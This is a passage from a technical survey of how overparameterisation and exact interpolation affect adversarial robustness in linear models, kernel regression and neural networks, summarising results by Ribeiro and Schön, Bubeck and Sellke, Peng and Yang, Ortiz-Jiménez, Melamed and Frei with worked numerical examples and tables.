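| 0.9 | 10 | 11 | 87 |
| 1.1 | 11.2 | 11.8 | 95 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 18.8 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.31 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.03 | 4.1 |
| Always predict zero | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

Adversarial risk peaks near n = p, as ordinary error does, and then falls below the lowest value that least squares reaches with fewer parameters than data points. Ribeiro and Schön conclude that extra parameters can make a model more robust. However, the last row of the table shows that the risk falls because w shrinks towards zero as p grows, and an attacker cannot change the output of a function that ignores its input. At this attack strength, always predicting zero gives a lower adversarial risk than every fitted model in the table.

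This kind of robustness doesn't help a classifier, because shrinking w doesn't move the boundary. For standard normal inputs, the distance to a boundary through the origin averages 0.80 whatever w is. Extra parameters can change which side of the boundary an input falls on, but not how far from the boundary inputs typically lie. Distances measured on the training points are misleading, because with random labels and p = 10n, the interpolator places every training point 3.00 from the boundary, while new inputs still average 0.80.

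### The norm of the attack and the scale of the inputs

If the attacker may change each coordinate by up to ε, the sum of the absolute weights replaces ||w|| in the risk formula. In the equal-variance model, ||w|| falls roughly as √(n/p), but Ribeiro and Schön conjecture from simulations that, for noiseless labels, the sum of the absolute weights stays near 0.8√n ||w*|| as p grows. The constant is plausible because a vector of p independent normal coordinates has a sum of absolute values about √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times √p times its length. So extra parameters protect against an attack of fixed Euclidean length but not against one of fixed size per coordinate.

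The simplest example uses many weak features. The label y is standard normal, and each of the p coordinates equals y/√p plus independent noise of variance 1/p. Giving every coordinate the weight 1/√p predicts y with a squared error of 1/p. At p = 100, the error is 0.01, and adding 0.01 to every coordinate moves the prediction by 0.1. At p = 10,000, the error falls to 0.0001, but the same change moves the prediction by 1, a full standard deviation of the label. A Euclidean attack of length 0.01 moves the prediction by 0.01 in both cases.

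The per-coordinate attack gets stronger in this example partly because each input coordinate shrinks as p grows. At p = 10,000 each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.014, so a change of 0.01 is nearly as large as its normal variation. Ribeiro and Schön argue that influential examples of high-dimensional fragility contain the same mismatch, often hidden, because they hold the Euclidean length of the inputs constant as p grows while also holding the attack's size per coordinate constant. They simulated data in which p noisy measurements reflect 20 underlying variables, with 200 training points. Ordinary error and Euclidean adversarial risk both kept falling beyond the threshold. Per-coordinate adversarial risk rose in proportion to p when they held the Euclidean length of the inputs constant, and stayed about level when they held the typical size of the largest coordinate constant.

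If the inputs keep a constant length as p grows, ||w||² approaches (S + ν)n instead of falling to zero. This limit grows with n, so a larger training set makes the interpolator easier to attack.

The regulariser also has to match the attack. With constant-length inputs and 100 training points, no ridge penalty stopped the sum of the absolute weights from growing with p. The lasso, which penalises that sum directly, stopped this growth, as did training against per-coordinate attacks.

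### Adversarial training moves the threshold

Adversarial training fits the worst-case errors instead of the ordinary ones. For linear regression with a Euclidean attack, it minimises

(1/n) Σ (|yᵢ - w·xᵢ| + ε||w||)².

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) calculates the exact error of adversarial training for standard normal inputs when the number of training points n and the number of parameters p grow in proportion. Ordinary error still peaks near p = n when the perturbation size ε is small, and the peak moves to higher values of p/n as ε grows. Moderate adversarial training also lowers ordinary error when there are more parameters than points, but increasing ε soon raises ordinary error when there are ten times as many points as parameters.

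The optimality conditions suggest why the peak moves. Write the minimum-norm interpolator as w = Σ βᵢxᵢ, with linearly independent training points. At an exact fit each residual is zero, where the absolute value has a kink, so its slope there can be any number sᵢ between -1 and 1. The interpolator minimises the adversarial objective if some choice of slopes satisfies Σ sᵢxᵢ = nεw/||w||. The only candidate is sᵢ = nεβᵢ/||w||, so the condition is

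ε ≤ ||w|| / (n max|βᵢ|).

Since ||w||² = Σ βᵢyᵢ, the right-hand side is at most the average |yᵢ| divided by ||w||. Near p = n, the interpolator's weights are very large and this bound is close to zero, so even weak adversarial training does not fit the data exactly. It fits exactly again only when p/n is high enough, which is consistent with a threshold that shifts with ε.

The condition also supports the case for more parameters. Ribeiro and co-workers showed in 2023 that the ordinary minimum-norm interpolator solves the adversarial training problem when attacks are below the limit. For labels of ±1, equal variances and p far above n, the limit is about √(p/n), so it grows as parameters are added. With 100 points and 10,000 parameters, interpolation minimizes the average worst-case error on the training set for attacks of length up to about 10. But a typical input then has length 100, and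 the ratio of the limit to the input length stays at 1/√n however many parameters are added. The worst-case error on a new input can also be much larger than the training average.

### The law of robustness

A more general argument for extra parameters uses the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of a change in a function's output to the change in its input. For a linear function it is ||w||. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that interpolating data smoothly takes about d times as many parameters as merely interpolating them, where d is the number of input coordinates. In the form that *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives, a model with p parameters that fits n noisy labels more closely than the noise level must have a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

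√(nd/p).

For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, this is 10 with 10,000 parameters and 1 with a million.

The theorem covers any model whose output depends smoothly on its parameters, provided the weights are at most polynomially large. It also assumes isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant over most of the input distribution. Gaussian inputs have this property, and Bubeck and Sellke also allow mixtures of such distributions. The proof works by counting functions. If inputs have a typical length of 1, a function with Lipschitz constant L varies by only about L/√d over typical inputs. The chance that one such function, chosen in advance, matches the noise in n labels is then around exp(-nd/L²), up to constants. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) essentially different functions, ignoring logarithms. For one of them to match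 the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the law.

The law applies to regression with noisy labels and gives only a necessary condition. Having nd parameters makes a smooth fit possible, but training need not find it. The law also doesn't imply that a linear model on raw inputs becomes smoother as it grows. Such a model has p = d, so adding coordinates raises both together and the bound stays at √n. This agrees with Ribeiro and Schön's formula for constant-length inputs, where ||w|| approaches √((S + ν)n). Extra parameters can help if they give the model more flexibility on the same inputs, but adding input coordinates also lets an attacker change more of them at once.

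The requirement is weaker without the isoperimetry assumption. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* finds that p of order n may be enough for general distributions. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later theorems also include a lower bound of order n^(1/d) on the Lipschitz constant for general distributions with bounded support, and Das and co-workers extended results of this type to common classification losses. The n^(1/d) arises because neighbours among n points in a bounded d-dimensional region are about n^(-1/d) apart. If noise gives two neighbours clearly different labels, an exact fit has to change from one label to the other within that distance, which requires a slope of order n^(1/d).

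For nonlinear models, replacing ||w|| with the Lipschitz constant in Ribeiro and Schön's formula gives only an upper bound on adversarial risk, because a function may be steep in a few places and flat elsewhere.

### A classification result in favour of interpolation

Minsker, Ndaoud and Shen's *Classification in the high dimensional Anisotropic mixture framework* (2025) studies two classes with means θ and -θ and noise whose variance differs between directions. It compares the minimum-norm interpolator with ridge-regularised versions of it. An extremely strong ridge penalty gives the averaging classifier, whose weight vector points in the same direction as the nearest-centroid classifier's when the classes are balanced. In high dimensions and under mild conditions, the interpolator's error rate is of the best possible order, and for some noise covariances it is strictly better than the averaging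 classifier's.

Fitting every label can help, as in an example with 100 training points in 10,000 dimensions and ||θ||² = 40. The noise has variance 1,000 in one direction, where θ has no component, and variance 1 in every other direction. Averaging the training points produces a random weight along the noisy direction, which is then multiplied by the large values that new inputs have there. With a typical draw of that weight, the averaging classifier misclassifies about 35% of new inputs. The same weight would also make scores vary widely on the training points, but the interpolator has to bring each of those scores to exactly +1 or -1. It therefore cuts the weight on the noisy direction by a factor of about 11 and makes up the difference in the other directions. Its error rate is about 0.4%.

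Minsker and colleagues also describe a model of outlier contamination in which interpolation remains optimal over large classes of signals while both the averaging classifier and Fisher's linear discriminant fail. This robustness to corrupted data is different from low adversarial risk. In the example above, the class means lie about 3.3 from the averaging classifier's boundary and 3.4 from the interpolator's, so a Euclidean attack on a class mean must be almost the same size for both.

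### How low-variance directions absorb label noise

In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well on ordinary inputs. Many low-variance directions make this possible, as a simple regression model shows. The model has one useful coordinate, with variance 1 and a true weight of 1, and m useless coordinates, each with a small variance v. The labels contain noise of variance ν, and m is much larger than n.

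1. The useless parts of different training points are nearly perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about mv. To shift the score of one training point by an amount E without affecting the others, the shortest possible change to w is a multiple of that point's useless part, with squared length E²/(mv).

2. Fitting the noise in all n labels this way adds about nν/(mv) to ||w||².

3. A new input has variance v in each useless coordinate, so the fitted noise disturbs its score with variance v × nν/(mv) = nν/m. If m is much larger than n, ordinary inputs hardly notice it.

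4. The useless coordinates also fit part of the real signal. They act like a ridge penalty of mv, and the useful weight shrinks from 1 to n/(n + mv).

Accurate predictions therefore require mv to be much smaller than n, or the signal is lost. But the noise contributes ν × n/(mv) to ||w||², which is large exactly when mv is much smaller than n. As ordinary error approaches the noise level, ||w|| grows without limit, and so does the adversarial risk at any fixed ε. Ordinary inputs vary only slightly in each useless direction, and the effects on the prediction largely cancel, whereas an attacker moves the input along the weight vector, which makes the effects add up.

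The table sets n = 1,000, v = 0.00001, ν = 0.25 and ε = 0.1 and varies the number of useless coordinates.

| Useless coordinates | Ordinary error beyond the noise | Squared length of w | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.003 | about 250 | 4.0 |
| 1 million | 0.0006 | 26 | 0.92 |
| 20 million | 0.03 | 2.1 | 0.42 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| None (no exact fit) | 0.00025 | 1 | 0.34 |

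Adding parameters reduces the sensitivity over most of this range, but fitting the data exactly always does some harm here, since a model that uses only the useful coordinate does better than any interpolator. Choosing the size by ordinary error would be a mistake, because the most accurate interpolator, with about a million useless coordinates, has more than twice the lowest adversarial risk in the table. If these weights were used for classification, an input with a score of 1 would lie about 0.2 from the boundary in the second row and 0.7 in the third.

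Hao and Zhang reach the general version of this conclusion in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024). According to the summary in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026), the adversarial risk of the minimum-norm interpolator can diverge in the same regimes where its ordinary risk tends to the best achievable.

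Label noise makes the problem worse but is not its only source. Peng and Yang report that Donhauser and co-workers (2021), who analysed linear regression and classification, found higher adversarial risk for the minimum-norm interpolator than for regularised alternatives. Their results include noiseless data. For regression with equal variances and no noise, the interpolator is the projection of w* onto the span of the training points, so rescaling it cannot bring it closer to w*. Shrinking w slightly barely raises the ordinary error but reduces ε||w|| proportionally, so some shrinkage always lowers the adversarial risk.

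With p = 2n, ||w*|| = 1 and ε = 0.5, the interpolator's adversarial risk is 1.02, and halving its weights reduces the risk to 0.88. Fitting the data exactly therefore raises the risk modestly here, and the risk does not diverge. Halving the weights would not help a classifier, so the harm in classification must come from the direction of w.

### Moving an input onto a noisy training point

The case against exact fitting is much stronger if an attacker can reach a mislabelled training point. Interpolating classifiers, whose robustness Belkin, Hsu and Mitra studied in 2018, fit every training label, so they give the wrong answer at every mislabelled point. If 10,000 training points are spread evenly over a unit square and 5% of their labels are flipped, a disc of radius 0.05 contains 3.9 mislabelled points on average. Away from the edges, only about 2% of test inputs have no mislabelled point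 within that distance. An attacker who can move an input by 0.05 can cause errors on nearly all the others, whatever the classifier does between training points. More data makes the mislabelled points denser, so smaller movements are enough.

Peng and Yang turn this into a precise theory for regression. They assume that inputs fill the d-dimensional unit cube with a density bounded above and away from zero, that the noise is normal, and that the true function has smoothness s, roughly its number of bounded derivatives. An attacker may move each input by up to ε. They measure the squared difference between the prediction at the moved input and the true function at the original one, and they ask how small any method can make its worst case over all functions of that smoothness. This is called the minimax risk. Without any requirement to fit the labels, it is of order

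ε^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(-2s/(2s+d)).

The first term is unavoidable because the true function may change between the original input and the moved one. The second is the usual error of learning from n noisy points. When ε = 0, the ordinary error of exact interpolators can shrink at the same rate as that of other methods.

When an attacker can move the test input, a method that must fit every training label to within a tolerance t has an extra term in its error. Each training point within the attacker's reach contributes (|ξᵢ| - t)², where ξᵢ is its label noise, or zero if |ξᵢ| is below t. The extra term is the average over test inputs of the largest such contribution. The lower bound follows almost immediately from the case where the true function is zero, because the attacker can move the input onto the noisiest training point within reach, where the fitted function has to lie within t of the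 noise. No architecture or training method can therefore avoid the extra term while fitting the labels this closely. To prove that the error need not be any larger, Peng and Yang start with a good smooth estimator and change its values only at the training points. They also describe continuous versions, with very narrow spikes around those points.

About nε^d training points lie within reach of a typical input, and the extra term depends on this number. For exact fits, or fits within a constant multiple of the noise level:

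- If nε^d tends to zero, the extra term is of order nε^d, the chance that any training point is within reach.
- If nε^d stays above a constant, the risk no longer tends to zero as data accumulate.
- If nε^d exceeds a constant times log n, the risk grows as log(nε^d), because the largest of k squared normal variables grows as log k.

Always predicting zero has bounded risk, so an exact fit eventually does worse than ignoring the data. A looser fit avoids this penalty if its tolerance is at least a large enough multiple of √(log n), the size of the largest noise among n points, because the extra term is then negligible. If the tolerance grows more slowly than √(log n) and ε is at least of order n^(-1/d), the risk falls more slowly than any power of n.

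In low dimensions, an exact interpolator can tolerate only much smaller attacks than an unrestricted method can. With d = 1 and s = 1, an unrestricted method keeps its ordinary rate for attacks up to order n^(-1/3), while an exact interpolator does so only up to order n^(-5/3). For n = 10,000, these limits are about 0.05 and 0.0000002, ignoring constants.

Peng and Yang's simulations use inputs between -2 and 2 and noise of variance 0.5. The table gives median losses over 100 repetitions for the function x³ - x with 80 training points. With that many points, about two lie within 0.05 of a given input, so an attack of size 0.05 could move the input to either of them.

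| Method | Fit to training labels | Loss, no attack | Loss, attack of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | Not constrained | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, altered at training points | Within about 0.9 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same, altered at training points | Within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial, singular kernel | Exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | Exact | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm two-layer network | Exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

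The first three methods give identical predictions except at the training points, so the rise in their losses comes only from how they fit those points. The singular-kernel method is a benign overfitter, nearly as accurate as the first method on ordinary inputs but about five times worse under attack. The network's results are harder to interpret because it predicts poorly even without an attack.

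More training data made the exact fit less accurate under attack. For the function x + cos(3x) and an attack of 0.1, the loss of the singular-kernel method, which fits the data exactly, rose from 1.233 to 2.246 as the training set grew from 80 to 300 points, while the local polynomial's loss fell from 0.191 to 0.121. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. On real data, they trained a network to predict the fuel consumption of 392 cars from weight and horsepower, each scaled to between 0 and 1. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the training data, the network's ordinary test error rose by 14%, and its error under an attack of 0.1 per coordinate more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. The attack did relatively less damage when the network used all seven predictors.

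### Kernel regression trained to an exact fit

A neural tangent kernel describes how a very wide network learns when its parameters barely move from their starting values. Training the network on squared error is then equivalent to kernel regression, in which the model is linear in a fixed set of features. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) studies this regression over the course of training, again with inputs in the unit cube, noisy labels and a fixed dimension d.

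If the true function is smooth enough and training stops at about n^((d+1)/(2s+d)) in Hou and colleagues' units, early stopping again acts as regularisation, and the adversarial risk is of the same order as Peng and Yang's best rate for unrestricted methods. If training continues, the regression converges to the minimum-norm interpolant, which fits every label. For normal noise, a bounded true function and an attack with nε^d tending to infinity, Hou and colleagues prove that the interpolant's adversarial risk is at least a constant times log(nε^d). The same bound holds at any training time beyond n^(6/d + 1), so it applies even before the regression fits every label.

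For this kernel, they do not show that ordinary error vanishes, and they cite work in which such interpolants fail to learn the true function even without an attack. The clean separation between the two errors comes from a modified kernel, adapted from Haas and co-workers, which adds a narrow spike:

K(x, x') + n^(-1/5) exp(-||x - x'||/n^(-3/d)).

For any fixed smooth function that vanishes near the edges of the cube, the ordinary error of the interpolant built from this kernel tends to zero, but its adversarial risk has the same lower bound of order log(nε^d).

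The spikes fit the noisy labels, as the useless coordinates did in the linear model. Each spike moves the fitted function to the label of one training point. The added term is practically zero between distinct training points, so on the training set it acts like a ridge penalty of n^(-1/5), and away from those points the fitted function is close to a ridge regression. For 1,000 points in two dimensions, a spike is about 0.00003 wide, while neighbouring points are about 0.03 apart. Only about three millionths of the square lies within one spike width of a training point. A random test input almost never lands in that region, but an attacker can choose one that does.

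Adversarial risk first fell and then rose with training time in experiments with the unmodified kernel on one-dimensional data, five-dimensional data and measurements from diabetes patients. It rose steeply in one dimension but levelled off at a high value on the other two data sets, which is weaker evidence of divergence. Hou and colleagues also tried a fix that leaves the trained model unchanged and combines its predictions at many randomly shifted copies of each input, discarding the extremes. This kept the risk stable in one dimension but performed poorly on the other data.

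### Noise, reach and dimension

The law of robustness and the results of Peng and Yang mostly describe different situations, though they seem to conflict because the first allows smooth interpolation given enough parameters and the second rules out robust interpolation at any model size. Peng and Yang hold the dimension d fixed while n grows, so training points eventually crowd together and nearby points with noisy labels force steep slopes, however many parameters the model has. The lower bound of order n^(1/d) measures this crowding. For a million points, n^(1/d) is 1,000 in two dimensions, about 2.7 in 14 and about 1.15 in 100. Once d exceeds log n, the crowding hardly matters and √(nd/p) becomes the binding limit, which extra parameters can relax.

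The size of an attack has to be compared with the spacing of the data, which grows with dimension. Ignoring constants, Peng and Yang's critical attack size for 10,000 points is 0.01 in two dimensions and 0.4 in ten. In the classification example with flipped labels, the attack must reach 0.05 in two dimensions and at least 0.56 in ten. The danger also depends on noise. On noiseless data, every training point within reach has the correct label, and Peng and Yang's extra term is zero. Even with noise, the divergence is slow, since raising nε^d from 100 to 10,000 only doubles log(nε^d). Growth without limit also requires unbounded noise, and a classifier's error rate cannot exceed 100%.

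In high dimensions, noisy training points are usually too far away for an attacker to reach, but the interpolator still isn't safe. Among 10,000 points spread evenly over a 100-dimensional unit cube, a new input's nearest neighbour is typically about 3 away, so an attacker who can move the input by at most 0.5 never reaches a training point. In the linear model with a million useless coordinates, two inputs are typically nearly 5 apart, yet an attack of size 0.1 raises the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.92. The weights that fitted the noise change the function's slope everywhere, so the attacker doesn't need to reach a noisy training point.

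## Whether the linear results hold for neural networks

In a linear classifier, the weight vector w alone determines how far each input lies from the boundary, and a formula gives the change in w when the training data shift. A neural network passes the input through several layers of weights with non-linear steps between them, so its boundary can bend and the slope of its output differs from input to input. No formula gives the network that results from retraining on shifted data. Researchers therefore measure the boundaries of trained networks or prove theorems about very small networks.

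### Measuring the distance in one subspace at a time

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, search a chosen subspace for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. Repeating the search over a sequence of perpendicular subspaces shows in which directions the boundary is close and in which it is far. For a linear classifier, the distance within a subspace is |w·x + b| divided by the length of the part of w that lies in it. For a network, the search finds the shortest perturbation only approximately.

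The first network had ten hidden layers of 500 neurons and was trained on 10,000 artificial points in 100 dimensions. One direction determined the label and the other 99 contained only noise. The network classified every test point correctly.

| Directions open to the perturbation | Median distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| The informative direction | 2.5 |
| All 99 noise directions | 12.4 |
| Three random directions | 27.9 |
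| Three random noise directions | 102 |

In a linear classifier, the first two distances would mean that w is about 11 degrees away from the informative direction. Measured along three random directions, the boundary seems eleven times further away than it is, so testing only random directions can overestimate the distance to it.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured how far the decision boundary was from images along the directions of the discrete cosine transform, which splits an image into coarse patterns (low frequencies) and fine detail (high frequencies). This transform approximates the principal components of natural images, and most of the variance is at low frequencies, so high frequencies are roughly the low-variance directions. On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close at low frequencies and far away at high ones, which is the reverse of what boundary tilting predicts. On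 CIFAR-10, the distances were more even. The MNIST result looks more like Tanay and Griffin's best SVM, whose weights were largest in high-variance groups.

An experiment tested whether the pattern came from the data or the architecture by swapping the low and high frequencies in every image and training new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the distances largely swapped too, so the pattern came from the data.

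When a network was trained on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed, its decision boundary was far from the images in the removed directions, and its accuracy on the original test images was only about three points lower than usual. A network trained on the original images classified just 27% of the filtered images correctly, so it depended heavily on fine detail. Fine detail in CIFAR-10 therefore carries signal, but most of that signal is also available at low frequencies.

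### Small shifts of the training data

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then built a data set that two different rules classify perfectly. The first coordinate is ε for one class and -ε for the other, so a single threshold on it separates the classes. Along the second coordinate, the classes alternate over twelve positions spaced 10 apart, so separating them takes eleven thresholds. The other 98 coordinates are noise of variance 1.

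When the same kind of network was trained at many values of ε, it used the alternating pattern for values below 0.2 and was almost insensitive to the first coordinate. Above 0.5, it used only the first coordinate. Test accuracy was 100% in both cases, and changing the random seed made no difference. Moving every training point by about 0.3 was therefore enough to replace one boundary with another almost perpendicular to it, even though the noise alone gives each point a length of about 10.

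The hard-margin linear SVM's boundary is the same for every ε above zero. The other 99 coordinates cannot separate the classes linearly, so putting weight on them always brings some training point closer to the boundary. This kind of sensitivity arises because a network can express two rules where a linear classifier can express only one, not because of division by a small singular value.

Just above ε = 0.5, the network's boundary lies about 0.5 from the training points or closer, while the alternating rule would keep it 5 away. At this ε, the first coordinate is also the lowest-variance direction in the data. Training therefore led the network to a low-variance direction that does predict the class, even though the resulting margin is ten times smaller. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conjecture that training favours boundaries that let straight lines connect points of the same class without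 leaving that class's region. At smaller ε, weight decay stopped the network from learning the task rather than leading it to the straight boundary.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use this mechanism to explain adversarial training, which slightly alters the training images at every step. On CIFAR-10, the alterations were concentrated in low frequencies, yet the distance to the boundary increased most at high frequencies. On ImageNet, the ordinary network's boundary was already much further away at high frequencies than the alterations could reach, so the alterations cannot simply have pushed it back. The researchers conclude that small shifts along some directions keep the network from using features in perpendicular directions, as in the artificial example. The evidence for images is less direct, because nobody knows in advance which features an image network uses.

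Altering a few training images can be enough to change a network's decision boundary near them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a trained CIFAR-10 network, replaced 100 training images with adversarial versions under the original labels, and trained it a little longer. The boundary moved much further away from those 100 images in the direction of the original attack. It changed far less around 1,000 unaltered images, and test accuracy stayed at 90%. A single angle of rotation is therefore a poor summary of how a training perturbation affects a network, because a network's boundary, unlike a linear one, can move in one place only.

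### How much of the training set a boundary needs

Retraining moves a network's boundary even when the data stay the same, because training starts from random weights. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2022) measures this movement as the share of inputs on which two training runs disagree. The hard-margin SVM has a unique solution, so its disagreement is zero. For networks, any effect of moving the training points has to be compared with the disagreement between runs on the same data.

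A second measure is how much of the training set is needed to reproduce the boundary. Lei and colleagues trained networks on a subset of the data and counted how often they disagreed with networks trained on all of it. For an SVM, the support vectors alone reproduce the boundary exactly. For networks, finding the best subset is infeasible, so they used a method that ranks training examples by importance. Across 1,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with training sets of 2,000 to 50,000 images, the larger the full training set, the faster disagreement fell as the share of data used increased. The boundary of a network trained on more data therefore depends on a smaller share of it.

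Lei and colleagues prove that a network has a low error rate if training on a small enough share s of the data reproduces its decision boundary. Their bound on the error rate contains the term 8s(1 + ln(1/s)), which exceeds 1 unless s is below about 3%, even with unlimited data and a perfect reproduction. The theorem therefore guarantees little at realistic shares, although the reproducibility of the boundary correlates well with test accuracy in their experiments.

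Adversarial training moved the network's decision boundary further from its inputs, but it also increased the disagreement between runs. For a linear SVM, a large margin limits both kinds of instability.

When Lei and colleagues gave 20% of the training images wrong labels, disagreement between runs first fell during training, then rose, then fell again. They attribute the rise to fitting the wrong labels. The rise and second fall resemble the linear peak near n = p, but they occur over training time with n and p fixed, and no training point moves.

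### Directions in which the data do not vary

When a linear classifier starts from zero weights, gradient descent never puts weight on a direction in which the training data have no component. Neural networks start from random weights, so they can end up with weight on such directions.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study a network with m neurons that computes the score

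N(x) = Σ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x).

Only the wᵢ are trained. Each uᵢ is fixed at 1/√m or -1/√m, and each wᵢ starts with random coordinates of variance 1/d, where d is the input dimension. The training points lie in a subspace of dimension d - ℓ, so they have no component in the ℓ directions orthogonal to it.

The gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is a weighted sum of training points, so every update lies in the subspace they span. The part of wᵢ in the empty directions keeps its random starting value however long training lasts.

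At an input x in the data's subspace, the slope of the score is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the k active neurons (those with wᵢ·x > 0). Its component in the empty directions is a sum of k independent random vectors, each with expected squared length ℓ/(md), so the component's squared length is about kℓ/(md). Melamed and colleagues prove that it is at least half of this with high probability. If half the neurons are active and half the directions are empty, this bound makes the component's length at least 0.35. An input whose coordinates are of ordinary size has length √d, while training effectively stops once the lowest scores reach a power of log d. When d is large, a step into the empty directions that is short compared with the input should therefore be enough to reduce such a score to zero.

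Neurons can switch on or off as the input moves, so a steep slope alone does not prove that the label changes. A second theorem constructs a perturbation that does change the label, and the same direction works for every input in the subspace. The proof needs at least 32(m - 1)log(m²d) empty directions, which is nearly 4,000 for a network of only ten neurons on 10,000 coordinates. Melamed and colleagues call this requirement a limitation of their technique. The bound on the perturbation's length is also loose. If half the directions are empty and a quarter of the neurons are both active and of the sign that the proof uses, the bound is 64 times the score, while a typical input has length 100.

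Starting from smaller random weights reduces the slope proportionally. Weight decay also reduces the slope, because it multiplies the untrained part of the weights by the same factor, just below 1, at every step. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, less than 1% of that part remains after 100,000 steps. Removing it does not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, because they have no component in the empty directions.

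Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on a three-layer network, using MNIST images projected onto their 32 leading principal components. Reducing the first layer's starting weights increased the distance to the boundary for attacks in the empty directions and for unrestricted attacks, but hardly increased it for attacks within the data's subspace.

### Low variance is not zero variance

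The projected images have zero variance in 752 of 784 directions. Melamed and colleagues found that 95% of the variance lies in 153 of 784 components for the original MNIST images and in 216 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10. These images still vary a little in many of the remaining directions, so training does change the weights there, but slowly.

In a linear model, gradient descent learns slowly along low-variance directions. If it minimises half the average squared error with step size η, the gap between the weight along a right singular vector of the centred data and its fitted value is multiplied by 1 - ηs² at each step, where s is the standard deviation of the data in that direction. The table uses η = 0.1.

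| Standard deviation s | Gap left after 1,000 steps | Gap left after 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 37% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Early in training, the weight along a low-variance direction is still close to its random initial value. With enough training, it approaches its fitted value, which may be very large. Either value can bring the decision boundary close to the data, but only the fitted value depends on the labels, so only it can reflect signal or overfitting. In a network, the other layers change at the same time, so the speed of training in the linear case is only a rough guide.

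The filtered CIFAR-10 images had exactly zero variance at high frequencies, yet the decision boundaries of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' networks were far away in those directions. An ordinary network even lost its sensitivity to high frequencies after a few extra epochs on filtered images. By Melamed and colleagues' argument, a network with a fully connected first layer could not lose this sensitivity without weight decay. The results probably differ because convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position. Small patches of a smooth image can still vary in every way that a filter measures, so training can change the whole filter. The argument about directions with no variance therefore doesn't transfer directly to convolutional networks.

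### A large margin in parameter space

Gradient descent on logistic loss leads a linear classifier to the hard-margin SVM. A similar result holds for two-layer networks of this type with offsets and both layers trained, but the margin it concerns is a different one. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, build on proofs by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky that training with very small steps, once the average loss is below 1/n, converges in direction to a point satisfying the KKT conditions of

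minimise ½||θ||² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

Here θ contains all the weights and offsets in the network. In a linear classifier without an offset, θ is w, and this is the hard-margin SVM problem. In a network, the slope at an input depends on which neurons are active and how their weights combine, so a small ||θ|| does not guarantee a small slope or a large distance to the boundary.

Suppose the inputs have 10,000 coordinates and form 100 very tight clusters, 50 in each class, whose centres μⱼ are perpendicular and have length 100. Two networks can each give every centre a score equal to its label:

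- A network with one neuron per cluster uses max(0, 2μⱼ·x/d - 1), which is 1 at its own centre and 0 at all the others.
- A network with one neuron per class uses max(0, Σμⱼ·x/d), where the sum runs over the centres of that class.

| Network | Smallest ½||θ||² | Distance from a centre to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per cluster | 100 | 71 |
| One neuron per class | 0.14 | 10 |

Nearly all of the first network's ½||θ||² comes from the offsets that keep each neuron inactive on the other clusters. Minimising ||θ|| therefore strongly favours the second network, although its boundary is seven times closer to the centres.

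Frei and colleagues prove a general version. They consider k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length √d and normal noise of variance at most 1 in each coordinate. The number of clusters has to be small enough relative to d, and the training set needs at least k(ln d)² points. Let c be the share of clusters that belong to the smaller class. For large enough d, every network that satisfies the KKT conditions classifies new inputs accurately, but a perturbation of length at most of order

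√(d/(c²k))

changes the label of nearly all of them. A robust network with one neuron per cluster also exists. It is accurate too, and changing its label takes a perturbation longer than √d/8 for nearly all inputs. If c stays fixed, the gap between the two lengths widens like √k.

The harmful perturbation is a multiple of Σyⱼμⱼ, the sum of the centres weighted by their labels. When the classes have equally many clusters, this vector points along the line between the class means, so Tanay and Griffin's deviation angle is zero. In the example, this is a high-variance direction, with a standard deviation of about 10. No linear classifier in the example can have an average distance to the boundary above 10, because that is half the distance between the class means. The network could achieve a much larger distance, but training doesn't find that solution. Its fragility therefore doesn't come from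 tilting towards low-variance directions.

The theorem holds for any number of neurons, so training fails to find a robust fit even when the network has enough neurons to represent one. Bubeck and Sellke's law does not rule out this failure.

### Where the perturbations of trained networks lie

Any test of whether adversarial perturbations concentrate in low-variance directions needs a baseline, because most directions in image space have low variance. On CIFAR-10, the 2,856 components beyond the first 216 contain 5% of the variance but make up 93% of the dimensions. A random perturbation would therefore have about 93% of its squared length in these components, and the equivalent figure for MNIST is 80%. Adversarial perturbations are concentrated in low-variance directions only if their share exceeds these baselines.

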